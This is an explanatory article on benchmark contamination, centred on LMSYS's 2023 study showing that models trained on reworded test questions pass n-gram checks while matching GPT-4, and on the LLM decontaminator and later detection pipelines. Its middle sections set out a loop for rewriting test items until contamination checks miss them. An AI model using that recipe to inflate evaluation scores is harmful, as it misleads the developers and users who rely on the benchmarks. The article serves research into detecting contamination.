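# LMSYS Org's LLM Decontaminator and Benchmark Contamination by Rephrased Test Questions

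## Benchmark contamination and the checks in use in 2023

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers of large language models publish their models' benchmark scores, and readers use them to compare what the models can do. The comparison is reliable only if the questions were not in the models' training data. Modern models are trained on a large part of the public internet, which includes many benchmark questions, so developers search their training data for test questions before they trust a score.

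Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that the usual searches for contamination are easy to evade. They trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions from three benchmarks, and it scored about as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The standard check did not detect the reworded questions. They also built a tool to detect them, the LLM decontaminator.

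The five authors were Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang, Lianmin Zheng, Joseph E. Gonzalez and Ion Stoica, all of UC Berkeley (Yang was also at Shanghai Jiao Tong University). They belonged to LMSYS Org, short for Large Model Systems, a collaboration that began in 2023 among researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. LMSYS is best known for Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote on them, and it became a non-profit corporation in September 2024. Yang and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint on 8 November 2023 and revised it on 11 November. LMSYS published a blog post about it, *Catch me if you can!*, on 14 November.

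### What contamination does to a score

Contamination is the presence of test material in training data, and it inflates test scores. A benchmark of 164 programming problems, for example, is a sample of the far larger set of problems that users might bring. Accuracy on the benchmark is a fair estimate of accuracy on the larger set only if the model has had no special preparation for the benchmark.

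The error in a benchmark score depends on how much of the benchmark has leaked and how much the leak helps the model. Suppose a share *c* of the questions has leaked, and the model has accuracy *a* on fresh questions and *b* on leaked ones, which are no easier than the rest. The published score is then (1 − *c*)*a* + *cb*, which is *c*(*b* − *a*) higher than it would be without the leak. For example, if a quarter of the questions have leaked and the model correctly answers 60% of fresh questions and all the leaked ones, its score is 70% instead of 60%. If the leak doesn't help, *b* equals *a* and the score is correct, however much of the test is in the training data.

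Some leaks help a model little or not at all. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, distinguish leaks of the question alone from leaks of the question with its answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) applied the same distinction to Meta's Llama models. The models generally did worse on questions that had leaked without their answers than on those that had leaked with them, and sometimes worse than on clean questions.

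### Three benchmarks

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is mostly a test of knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes its 57 subjects, which range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Every question has four options, and the score is the percentage of correct answers, so guessing earns about 25%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% in 2020, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at roughly 89.8%. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing exams. Much of the material was therefore on the web before it was in the benchmark, and there is a fair chance that a model's web training data includes some of it.

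HumanEval tests programming. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and the program counts as correct only if it passes every unit test for that problem. Problems have an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote all 164 problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) because their models trained on GitHub, which already held solutions to problems from many sources. More than ten public repositories there contained solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

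The HumanEval score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Chen and colleagues draw n attempts per problem (they used 200), count the c attempts that pass, and average 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The 2023 paper reports pass@1, for which this expression reduces to c/n, the share of attempts that pass.

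Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 grade-school math problems written by people, with about 1,000 reserved for the test. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and only the final number is scored. The researchers tried to avoid problems that share a template, so that models couldn't do well on the test just by recalling patterns from the training set.

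### N-gram overlap

The most common check in 2023 was n-gram overlap. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or, in some versions, characters or tokens (the word fragments that models process). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) lowercased all text, removed the punctuation, and counted a test item as contaminated if any run of 13 words in it also appeared in the training data. For benchmarks with short items, they used shorter runs, usually of at least eight words.

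They had meant to clean the training data with the same rule, removing each match and some text around it. A bug left part of the overlap in place, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so they measured the overlap's effect afterwards.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI checks for contamination by deleting all spaces and symbols, picking three random 50-character strings from each test item, and flagging the item if any of the three appears in a training text.

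Both rules demand an exact match, and it takes very little to break one. Suppose a test contains this (invented) question:

> A gardener plants 6 rows of 12 tulips each and picks 50 tulips before noon. How many tulips remain?

and the training data contains this one:

> A gardener plants 6 rows of 12 tulips each and cuts 50 tulips before noon. How many tulips remain?

The question has 19 words and therefore seven runs of 13 words. The changed word is the eleventh, which falls inside all seven, so GPT-3's rule finds no match. GPT-4's rule also misses the pair, because the longest stretch the two versions share is only 38 of the test question's 79 characters, not counting spaces. Both versions have the same answer, 22, so a model that has learned the answer to one has learned it for both. A ten-word rule would catch this pair because the first ten words match, but it would miss the pair if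 one of those words were also changed. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that a small difference between two texts can cause its check to miss a match.

Checking for shorter runs of identical words can cause the opposite error, flagging questions that are unrelated. Yang and colleagues give two multiple-choice questions from group theory as an example. One concerns groups whose order is the square of a prime, and the conditions under which a certain kind of subgroup is normal. The other asks whether every group of order 42 has normal subgroups of orders 7 and 8. Knowing the answer to one doesn't help with the other. But both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", which together with their letters A to D make 12 identical words in a row. A 10-word check therefore flags the pair, while a 13-word check does not.

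Long runs of matching text also produce false positives. Brown and colleagues flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks (QuAC, SQuAD 2 and DROP). When they inspected the matches, they found that the training data contained the passages, which the test supplies anyway, but not the questions or answers.

Developers still use this simple, fast method. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) combines 13-grams with 7-grams and exempts common phrases. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes lexical overlap as standard practice and grades each test item by the share of its 50-character substrings that occur in the training text. *Beyond Rephrasing* (July 2026) relies on a 13-gram check but notes that the check does not rule out paraphrased leakage.

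### Embedding similarity

The main alternative in 2023 was to compare meanings using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, (*u* · *v*)/(|*u*||*v*|), which multiplies two lists *u* and *v* entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of their vector lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. A developer embeds every test and training item and flags the test-training pairs that score above some cut-off. The two tulip questions would score very high.

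The similarity cut-off is hard to choose. Ravaut and colleagues note that the developers of the Open-Platypus training set chose 80%. Yang and colleagues found that questions within a single MMLU subject resemble one another far more in some subjects than in others. A cut-off of 0.8 suits abstract algebra, where even unrelated questions are similar, but it misses reworded sociology questions. Lowering it to 0.4 to catch them produces many false positives in algebra. Separate cut-offs for each subject would presumably help, but setting them would require known rewordings in each subject.

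In the example in LMSYS's blog post, embedding similarity also has difficulty distinguishing a reworded high-school US history question from other questions in the same subject. It can miss translated questions too, because most embedding models produce different embeddings for the same question in two languages unless they were trained on multilingual data.

### Checks that need the model

Unlike those two checks, decoding matching and influence functions examine the model itself. In decoding matching, a tester gives the model the first part of a test question and sees whether it completes the rest. This is useful when a company keeps its training data secret, but the result is weak evidence either way, because a model may complete a question it never saw, and a model trained on a rewording will not reproduce the original. Influence functions require both the model and its training data.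 They estimate how strongly each training item influences each test item, and a person then reads the training items with the highest estimates. Yang and colleagues consider this impractical because of the computation involved.

Their comparison of the four methods, for M training items and N test items, comes to this:

| Check | Needs training data | Needs the model | Computation grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
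| N-gram overlap | yes | no | MN |
| Embedding similarity | yes | no | MN + M + N |
| Decoding matching | no | yes | N |
| Influence functions | yes | yes | M² + MN |

M can run to billions, so the M² in the last row is prohibitive.

### What developers had already found

By November 2023 several developers had reported benchmark leaks in their own training data. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used a looser matching rule than OpenAI's. It looks for matching runs of more than ten tokens and allows up to four mismatches, provided the first ten tokens match exactly. The rule can catch a passage with a swapped word but is unlikely to catch a rewritten sentence. Their MMLU figures count only matches of at least 50 tokens. Even so, 1,536 of the 14,042 test questions, about 11%, had at least 80% of their tokens inside such matches. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 78.2%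 of these correctly, compared with 68.9% of the whole test. The effect on the overall score looked small, since the model scored 68.0% on questions with less than 20% overlap.

OpenAI found 25% of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the full benchmark and 65.58% of the part that the check did not flag. OpenAI's contamination estimates were about 0.6% for MMLU and about 1% for GSM8K, although it had deliberately included some of GSM8K's training questions in GPT-4's training. Llama 2's 11% and GPT-4's 0.6% for MMLU are weak evidence of which company was more careful, since both the data and the rules for counting contamination differ.

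In both cases, the evidence that contamination had little effect comes from comparing the score on the full benchmark with the score on its clean part. If the training data contains a reworded copy of a question, the check misses it and classifies the question as clean, which raises the score that is meant to show performance without contamination.

Synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, makes this kind of contamination more likely because the writing model can reword a familiar problem. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Textbooks Are All You Need* with phi-1, a small Microsoft model for Python trained on some 880,000 machine-written exercises. A 13-gram check of the exercises against HumanEval found four matches, all false alarms. They judged n-grams "not refined enough" for finding similar code and instead combined embeddings with syntax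 trees, which record a program's structure but not its variable names or comments. Depending on how strict the comparison was, 71 to 116 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a close match among the exercises.

At the strictest setting, phi-1 solved 81.7% of the 71 matched problems and 26.9% of the other 93. StarCoder, a much larger model with different training data, also did better on the matched problems (57.7% against 29.0%), so at least part of phi-1's gap must have come from those problems being easier. The researchers then deleted the similar exercises and retrained the model. At the loosest setting, which removed about 40% of the exercises, the overall score fell from 50.6% to 45.1%, still above StarCoder's 41.5%, and they concluded that contamination did not explain phi-1's performance. This is a fairly convincing defence of phi-1's ranking above StarCoder, and a much harder test than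 any n-gram check. It does not show how much of the 5.5-point drop came from removing near-copies of test problems and how much from having fewer exercises to learn from.

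## How training on rephrased test questions raised scores

LMSYS trained a group of 13-billion-parameter models, "Llama-rephraser", on a reworded version of the test, and they passed OpenAI's contamination check. Its blog post opened as if announcing a breakthrough and explained the training data in the next paragraph.

### Rewriting until the check finds nothing

Yang and colleagues call a reworded test item a rephrased sample. It keeps the meaning of the original but gets past the usual checks. They produced their samples with a short loop, which the paper sets out as Algorithm 1. For each test item *t*:

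1. A strong language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, writes a new version *s*.
2. A contamination check compares *s* with *t*. Any check will do, including n-gram overlap and embedding similarity.
3. If the check finds no match, *s* goes into the rephrased test set.
4. If the check finds a match, the model tries again, up to a fixed number of retries. After that the loop gives up on the item and records a blank.

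They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, above zero to get varied rewrites. They also wrote the checks into their general prompt, which asks for no more than ten repeated words in a row and no 50 identical characters in a row, the length of match that OpenAI's check looks for. The rewrites are therefore designed to get past the checks, unlike accidental rewordings on the web.

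In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at the farmers' market for $2 each. The question is how much she makes per day, and the answer is $18. In the rephrased version, the ducks "produce" the eggs, and "eats three for breakfast every morning" becomes "consumes three of them for her morning meal". The numbers, the muffins and the farmers' market stay the same. A human reader would recognise the problem, but the two versions never share more than four words in a row. A check for four-word matches would catch the pair, but it would also flag a lot of unrelated text.

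No step in the loop checks that a rewritten question still has the same answer. If the rewriting model garbled some questions, the training data contained errors, and accurate rewrites might have raised scores further.

The researchers rewrote MMLU questions in two ways, each in both English and Chinese. In the "full prompt" version, they reworded the question and its four options. In the "question only" version, they reworded only the question, as a control, because identical options often cause false positives in n-gram checks.

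For HumanEval, the researchers told the rewriting model to rename the variables, reword the comments, swap one kind of loop for another, make up new input and output examples and, if feasible, use a different algorithm. It could also insert dead code (lines that do nothing), because the usual checks don't strip it out. The researchers also had the Python programs translated into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java.

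### The scores

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the MMLU and GSM8K rewrites, and CodeLlama, Meta's version of Llama 2 for programming, on the HumanEval rewrites. They trained 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of each model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers (pass@1 for HumanEval), with GPT-4's scores from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* for comparison.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | 7B model | 13B model |
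|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (GPT-4: 86.4) | none | 45.3 | 54.8 |
| | English rewrites, question only | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| | English rewrites, full prompt | 82.0 | 85.9 |
| | Chinese rewrites, question only | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| | Chinese rewrites, full prompt | 74.3 | 80.9 |
| | the test set itself | 100 | 100 |
| HumanEval (GPT-4: 67.0) | none | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| | Python rewrites | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| | C translations | 45.7 | 48.2 |
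| | translations into five languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |
| | the test set itself | 100 | 100 |
| GSM8K (GPT-4: 92.0) | none | 14.6 | 28.7 |
| | English rewrites | 86.7 | 95.3 |
| | the test set itself | 100 | 100 |

Training on fully reworded English questions brought Llama 2 13B to within half a point of GPT-4 on MMLU and above it on GSM-8K. On HumanEval, CodeLlama 7B and 13B both scored higher than GPT-4, though the 7B model's score was only slightly higher.

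### How far an answer carries

The models evidently connected each test question with the reworded version they had trained on and gave the answer they had learned, even when that version was in Chinese. If they had memorised only strings of words, they would have gained little from the rewrites.

Training on rewritten questions raises scores less as the rewrites move further from the originals, at least for fully reworded questions and for code. On MMLU, the 13B model scored five points lower after training on Chinese rewrites than on English ones. On HumanEval, training on Python rewrites led to about 74 more solved problems out of 164, while training on C translations led to only about 20 more. The drop was larger on HumanEval probably in part because an MMLU answer is a letter, which is the same in any language, whereas a model that has learned a C program must still write the Python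 one.

Unlike in the other rows, the Chinese rewrites did better than the English ones in the "question only" rows, probably because the answer options were left unchanged. A model can recognise many questions by their options alone, and the wording or language of those questions then hardly matters. These rows are therefore a weak test of rewording, and the full-prompt score of 85.9, which LMSYS also quotes, is more reliable.

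Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between the five-language set (67.1) and C alone (48.2) to the variety of languages. They suggest that a model that sees one task solved in several languages learns that different-looking programs do the same job. That may be right, but the five-language set also contains about five times as many programs, and it includes JavaScript, which they consider closer to Python than C is. They report no score for JavaScript alone, so the cause is unclear.

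Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, tested translation more widely. They trained Llama 3 8B, a later Meta model, on MMLU's test questions in seven languages, one language at a time, and scored it in English. The model scored 63.8% before this training, 71.1% after training on Chinese, 80.6% after Spanish, and 98.0% after the English original. German added less than two points. On ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, training on the Chinese and Korean versions lowered the score. Training on translated questions can therefore raise English scores, but much less reliably than the 2023 table suggests. Poor translation may explain some of this, since Llama 3 8B produced the translations and Yao and colleagues call them imperfect.

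They also checked their own models for memorised text by asking them to reproduce the text of a question's options. By their measure, the model trained on the English test reproduced 73% of it, the model not trained on the test 10%, and the model trained on a Chinese version about 2%. This check would therefore have missed the contamination in the Chinese-trained model.

In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) did the reverse, training ten models on the original questions of five benchmarks and then scoring them on altered versions. They altered the questions with 20 methods, including synonyms, new sentence structure and translation. For each method, they compared the contaminated model with its clean counterpart and counted the questions that only one of them got right. No method reduced this count significantly on all five benchmarks, compared with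 leaving the questions unchanged. A benchmark's owner therefore can't rely on rewording the test to correct for leaked questions.

### An extreme dose

The 2023 experiments used far more contamination than a developer would pick up by accident. Yang and colleagues trained on rewrites of the whole test set, and for MMLU they report 16 epochs, or 16 passes through the rewrites. In ordinary training, such rewrites would be scattered through a vast amount of other text.

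Sun and colleagues tested an intensive training recipe and a milder one, in which they mixed the test questions with 20,000 ordinary training examples and went through the mixture once. Accuracy rose significantly in the vast majority of cases across the two recipes. Leaked questions can therefore probably raise scores in fewer than sixteen passes, although Sun and colleagues used the original questions, and rephrased ones may need more repetition.

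The comparison with the untrained models is also uneven. On GSM8K, the trained models' prompts included no solved examples ("0-shot"). The untrained models' scores match those in the Llama 2 paper, for which Meta included eight solved examples in each prompt ("8-shot"). Solved examples usually help, so this difference can't account for the gains. But fine-tuning also gives a model practice with the format and type of question, and Yang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a similar number of questions from outside the test.

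Work by Cobbe and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much such practice helps on GSM8K. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the benchmark's roughly 7,500 official training problems, and it solved around 20% of the test problems. They estimated that even the 175-billion-parameter model would need at least 100 times as much training data to reach 80%. Llama 2 is a better model to start from, but it is hard to believe that practice alone would have raised its score from 28.7% to 95.3%.

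A more serious gap is that the researchers rewrote every question, so they had none left to test whether the models had improved on questions they had not seen in any form. They also did not score the models on other benchmarks. The gains could in principle include some real improvement in answering MMLU-type questions.

Yao and colleagues' results suggest that most of such a gain comes from memorization. They replaced the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. This makes the test easier for anyone who understands the question, because the new options are often unrelated to it. The contaminated models struggled to benefit, as one would expect if they had memorized all four options as correct answers. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that the 2023 study lacked held-out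 questions and a realistic training mix. When they included both, scores still rose.

The 2023 result shows that a model can pass the standard contamination check and still have a hugely inflated score. A dishonest developer could arrange this cheaply, with one or a few calls to GPT-4 per test question. The experiments did not measure how much any released model had gained from reworded questions.

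### When only the numbers differ

Janet's problem and its rewrite have the same answer. Yang and colleagues also found a pair of problems in GSM8K, one in the training set and one in the test set, whose answers differ.

In the test problem, Emil is 19, and when he is 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The task is to find his father and brother's combined age today. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and when she is 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. The task is again to find the other two people's combined age today. Yang and colleagues describe the problems as differing only in their numbers, although the names and the sentence order differ too.

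The same method solves both problems. If someone is *p* years old now and the comparison applies when they are *q*, the two relatives will then be 2*q* and *q*/2. Each is *q* − *p* years younger today, so their combined age is 2*q* + *q*/2 − 2(*q* − *p*), or *q*/2 + 2*p*. This gives 50 for Emil and 47 for Diane.

Yang and colleagues lean towards counting Diane's problem as contamination. They expect a model trained on such pairs to memorise solutions and do poorly on anything outside the pattern, in which case its score would not measure mathematical ability. They did not test this, and they left the field to debate whether such cases count as contamination.

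Diane's problem is almost certainly also a duplicate under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, which counts a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Its inclusion was a mistake by the benchmark's own standards, since Cobbe and colleagues had tried to keep such near-copies out.

On the other hand, Diane's problem comes from a training set that OpenAI published for people to train on. Memorising its answer, 47, doesn't help with Emil's problem, which has a different answer. A model benefits only if it has learned the method and can redo the arithmetic, which is more or less what learning mathematics means. Developers also produce such variants on purpose. *Training and Evaluating Language Models with Template-based Data Generation* (2024) describes a training set of 7,473,000 problems, with 1,000 made from each of 7,473 templates. If a problem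 still counts as contamination after its numbers are changed, a set like that would almost certainly be contaminated.

The effect of training on rephrased test questions depends largely on whether models learn the method or only the particular problem. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) used templates to generate new versions of 100 GSM8K questions, with different names and numbers. All 25 models in the study tended to do worse on the new versions, which looked like evidence that they had learned particular problems rather than the method.

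Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reanalysed the experiment with 20 of the models. After accounting for the fact that 50 variants of one question are not independent, they found a significant change in only eight models. They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder whether or not a model has seen the original. The correction is substantial, but with only 100 underlying questions, the reanalysis could easily miss a modest drop.

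*GSM-SEM* (2026) reports that models sometimes still gave the recorded answer to faulty question variants in which the numbers, and therefore the calculation, had changed.

Better evidence about memorisation would not settle whether a similar training problem counts as contamination, however. If a model easily applies a method to new numbers, its success looks less like rote memory, but a training problem like Diane's also helps it more with Emil's. Yao and colleagues define contamination as knowledge of the test that does not generalise. By that definition, the same training problem could contaminate one model and properly teach another. The definition is coherent, but it gives no rule for deciding which problems to delete before training.

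It seems more useful to ask whether the training data contains more such near-twins of the test questions than of users' questions. If it does, the score overestimates performance on users' questions, even if the model really learned the method. If near-twins are equally common for both, the score is a fair estimate. Yang and colleagues give one pair and don't count how many there are, so their example can't show how much GSM8K scores are affected.

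## How the LLM decontaminator works and how accurate it is

N-gram checks miss reworded questions, and embedding similarity tends to find them along with many unrelated ones. The LLM decontaminator uses embeddings only to shortlist training texts for each test question. A strong language model then checks whether each shortlisted text and the test question are the same question.

### One pair, step by step

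Yang and colleagues give an example from MATH, a benchmark covering algebra, geometry, number theory and other fields, with about 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. One test problem is:

> How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?

The training set contains this one:

> How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?

Both questions have the answer 81, but the longest run of words they share is "How many". Each is nine words long, so a check for ten-word overlaps would miss even an exact copy.

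The paper sets out the tool's procedure as Algorithm 2. Its inputs are a training set, a test set, a number *k* and a prompt template. For this test question, it works as follows:

1. The program embeds the test question and all the training problems.
2. The program computes the similarity between the test question and each training problem and keeps the *k* most similar problems, the "top-k". If *k* is 1 and the twin is the closest match, the twin is the only candidate.
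3. The program inserts the test question and the candidate into the template, which instructs the judge to compare them and return "True" or "False". "True" means that the candidate might be a rephrased version of the test question.
4. If the judge returns "True", the program records the pair. It then moves on to the next candidate, and after the last candidate to the next test question.

The decontaminator outputs a list of pairs, and the developer can delete the training texts in it. LMSYS's published example command uses Sentence-BERT embeddings with GPT-4 as the judge, but users can substitute other models for both.

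### Why the tool needs both stages

Without a shortlist, the judge would have to compare every test question with every training text, which for MATH would mean 37.5 million comparisons. The shortlist reduces this to *k* comparisons per test question. With *k* = 1, a full check takes 5,000 judge calls for MATH, 164 for HumanEval and 14,042 for MMLU, however large the training set is.

Every text in the training set needs an embedding, so the embedding work still grows with the size of the set. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 GPUs to embed 260 gigabytes of training data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Those 260 gigabytes included all the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the pretraining data, the much larger body of general text that a model first trains on.

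Embedding similarity can greatly overstate contamination when no language model checks the matches, especially in a specialised field. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, searched general training sets for questions from cybersecurity benchmarks. Embedding similarity alone found matches for 28% of one benchmark, CyberMetric-500, in the fine-tuning set Tülu 3. When a language model checked the matches, the figure was 0.6%. They attribute the inflated figure partly to vocabulary that security texts share.

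Using a small *k* saves judge calls, but with *k* = 1 the tool records at most one training text per test question. If the training set contains five rewordings of a question, four will remain after the clean-up unless the developer runs the tool again. The tool can also miss a question's duplicates entirely, because the judge only checks the *k* closest texts and the closest text is not always a duplicate. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for duplicates of Codeforces problems, using their broader definition, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the problems, while 75.9% had a duplicate among the top 100.

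### The accuracy test

Yang and colleagues tested the tool on pairs they had already classified. Each setting had 100 test questions paired with their rewrites and 100 random pairs. The score is F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged pairs that are real rewrites) and recall *R* (the share of real rewrites that the method flags) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A perfect method scores 1, and one that finds no rewrites scores 0. Flagging all 200 pairs would score 0.67.

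LMSYS Org tested the decontaminator on three MMLU subjects, with questions rewritten in English and Chinese, and on HumanEval, with problems rewritten in Python, C and JavaScript. For comparison, it also ran a 10-gram check and an embedding similarity check with fixed cut-offs. The embedding check used Multi-QA on both benchmarks, plus a multilingual model on MMLU and CodeLlama on HumanEval.

| Rewrites | 10-gram | Multi-QA embeddings | Multilingual or CodeLlama embeddings | LLM decontaminator |
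|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, English | 0 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.960 |
| Algebra, Chinese | 0 | 0.179 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Sociology, English | 0 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.940 |
| Sociology, Chinese | 0 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.950 |
| US history, English | 0 | 0.805 | 0.111 | 0.970 |
| US history, Chinese | 0 | 0 | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| HumanEval, Python | 0 | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.995 |
| HumanEval, C | 0 | 0.774 | 0.438 | 0.974 |
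| HumanEval, JavaScript | 0 | 0.788 | 0.503 | 0.980 |

The zeros for the 10-gram check are partly by design, since the researchers produced the rewrites to get past such checks.

The paper correctly claims that the LLM decontaminator has the highest minimum and the highest average F1 score. Its lowest score is 0.940, while Multi-QA embeddings alone score 0.020 on sociology in Chinese and 0 on US history in Chinese, and the multilingual embedding model scores 0.111 on US history in English. LMSYS's blog post overstates the result by describing the tool as more robust "in all cases", with the highest F1 scores. At least one of the embedding models beat the tool in four of the six MMLU settings. For example, Multi-QA scored higher on the English rewrites in algebra (0.985 against 0.960) and sociology (0.985 against 0.940).

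The 0.111 is strange because the same model, with the same cut-off, scored 0.985 when the history rewrites were in Chinese, and there is no obvious reason why English rewrites of English questions would be harder to match. Yang and colleagues mention the model's difficulty with US history but don't explain it. Without that setting, the multilingual model would average 0.969 on MMLU and the tool 0.964. The HumanEval results are better evidence for the tool, because both embedding models did much worse on translated programs and the tool did not.

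In the MMLU tests, the tool raised no false alarms. Its precision was therefore 1, and F1 simplifies to 2*R*/(1 + *R*), where *R* is recall. An F1 score of 0.94 means it found about 89 of the 100 rewrites, and 0.99 means about 98.

The lack of false alarms is weak evidence of how the judge performs in real use, because random pairs are easy to tell apart. In real use, the judge receives the training texts that most resemble the test question out of thousands or millions, and many of them share its topic and format but ask something else. A test with 100 random pairs can't rule out that the judge wrongly flags 1% of these near matches, which could produce about 140 false alarms in an MMLU check with 14,042 calls. The random pairs probably also inflate the score of embedding similarity, which did much worse in the search for cybersecurity questions.

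Spiesberger and colleagues tested a newer judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on 190 hand-labelled matches from their own search. It recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It did worse on pairs labelled "subset", missing 30.4% of them for Codeforces. They had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs to reduce false alarms. This test is more realistic than the one from 2023, but it is small, and their definition of a duplicate makes the judge's task harder.

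Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, reports lower scores for the LMSYS tool itself, with an F1 of 0.81 on paraphrases written by GPT-4 and 0.55 on training items that resembled the test only in concept. The study is small and includes little detail about how the tool was run, so these figures are weak evidence.

### NVIDIA's reversed search

NVIDIA used the method in 2024 to clean a set of machine-written mathematics problems (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues, 2024, *OpenMathInstruct-2*). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had written new questions similar to those in the GSM8K and MATH training sets, so some could easily have been rewordings of test questions.

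They reversed the direction of the search, retrieving the five most similar test questions from four benchmarks for each new question. They asked the Llama model twice whether each pair were paraphrases, with the questions in opposite orders, because a judge's answer can depend on which text comes first. This takes ten calls per new question, or about 5.7 million calls for all 569,000. They removed a question if any of the ten answers was yes, which left 519,000.

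The reversed search needs far more judge calls because the number of calls grows with the training set. But it checks every training question, so it can find all the rewordings of a test question, not just the closest one. Removing a question after a single yes from the judge probably deletes some harmless questions too, so the 50,000 deletions are not a reliable count of leaked questions. Losing harmless questions matters little when a developer can generate more.

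Such a search protects only the benchmarks the developer includes. Omni-MATH, a benchmark of advanced competition problems, came out after Toshniwal and colleagues had finished training. They later found about 1.4% of its test questions in their training data.

### A judge that names the kind of leak

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA's October 2026 report on two open models, describes a more elaborate version of the decontaminator. NVIDIA used it to check its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data against 30 benchmarks.

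The pipeline first reduces each training sample to its problem statement and removes boilerplate that recurs across the dataset. It then gives the sample two scores against every benchmark question. The first is the share of the question's 8-word and 13-word sequences that appear in the sample, which can reveal a copy buried in a long text. The second is the highest embedding similarity between any 512-byte chunk of the sample and any 512-byte chunk of the question, which can reveal a paraphrase. For each question, the pipeline shortlists the 20 samples with the highest combined score and the top two on each individual score. It discards pairs that score low on both measures and sends the rest to the judge, Claude Opus 4.6.

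The judge no longer answers just true or false. It chooses one of six labels, four of which count as contamination:

- **Direct copy:** the sample reproduces the question or its answer with at most minor edits.
- **Paraphrase:** the sample restates the same specific problem.
- **Answer leakage:** solving the training problem yields the benchmark's answer.
- **Method leakage:** the same method solves both problems, which differ only in surface details or numbers.

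The other two labels are for pairs that share only a topic or style and for unrelated pairs. The judge also rates from 0 to 4 how important it is to remove the sample, and the pipeline removes samples with a contaminating label and a rating of at least 3. Diane's age problem, which Yang and colleagues left open to debate, fits the definition of method leakage, so whether it stayed in the training set would depend on its rating.

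NVIDIA tested the pipeline on altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It altered the questions in 13 ways and at up to four strengths. Some alterations only added typing errors or cut part of the text, while in others a language model paraphrased the question, translated it or made it more general. NVIDIA used a different model as the judge to prevent it from recognising its own rewrites. The negatives were unaltered questions from a different benchmark in the same field.

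The judge caught 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions, with one false alarm among 12,763 negatives. Embedding similarity alone caught 61.2% and 47.4% at a cut-off that produced no false alarms, and n-gram overlap caught about a quarter. The share of altered questions that at least one of the three methods caught varied with the type of alteration:

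| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| More general version | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Many of the missed rewordings had been altered so heavily that they could no longer be traced to one original question, but NVIDIA still counted them as contaminated. The overall figures therefore probably understate how well the pipeline finds recognisable rewordings.

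The false-alarm figure is harder to apply to real data. Harmless pairs from the same field are a better test than random pairs, but they aren't the closest matches from NVIDIA's own training set. Of the pairs the judge received from that set, it rated only about 3% as severe contamination. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of the harmless pairs, about a third of the flagged pairs would be false alarms.

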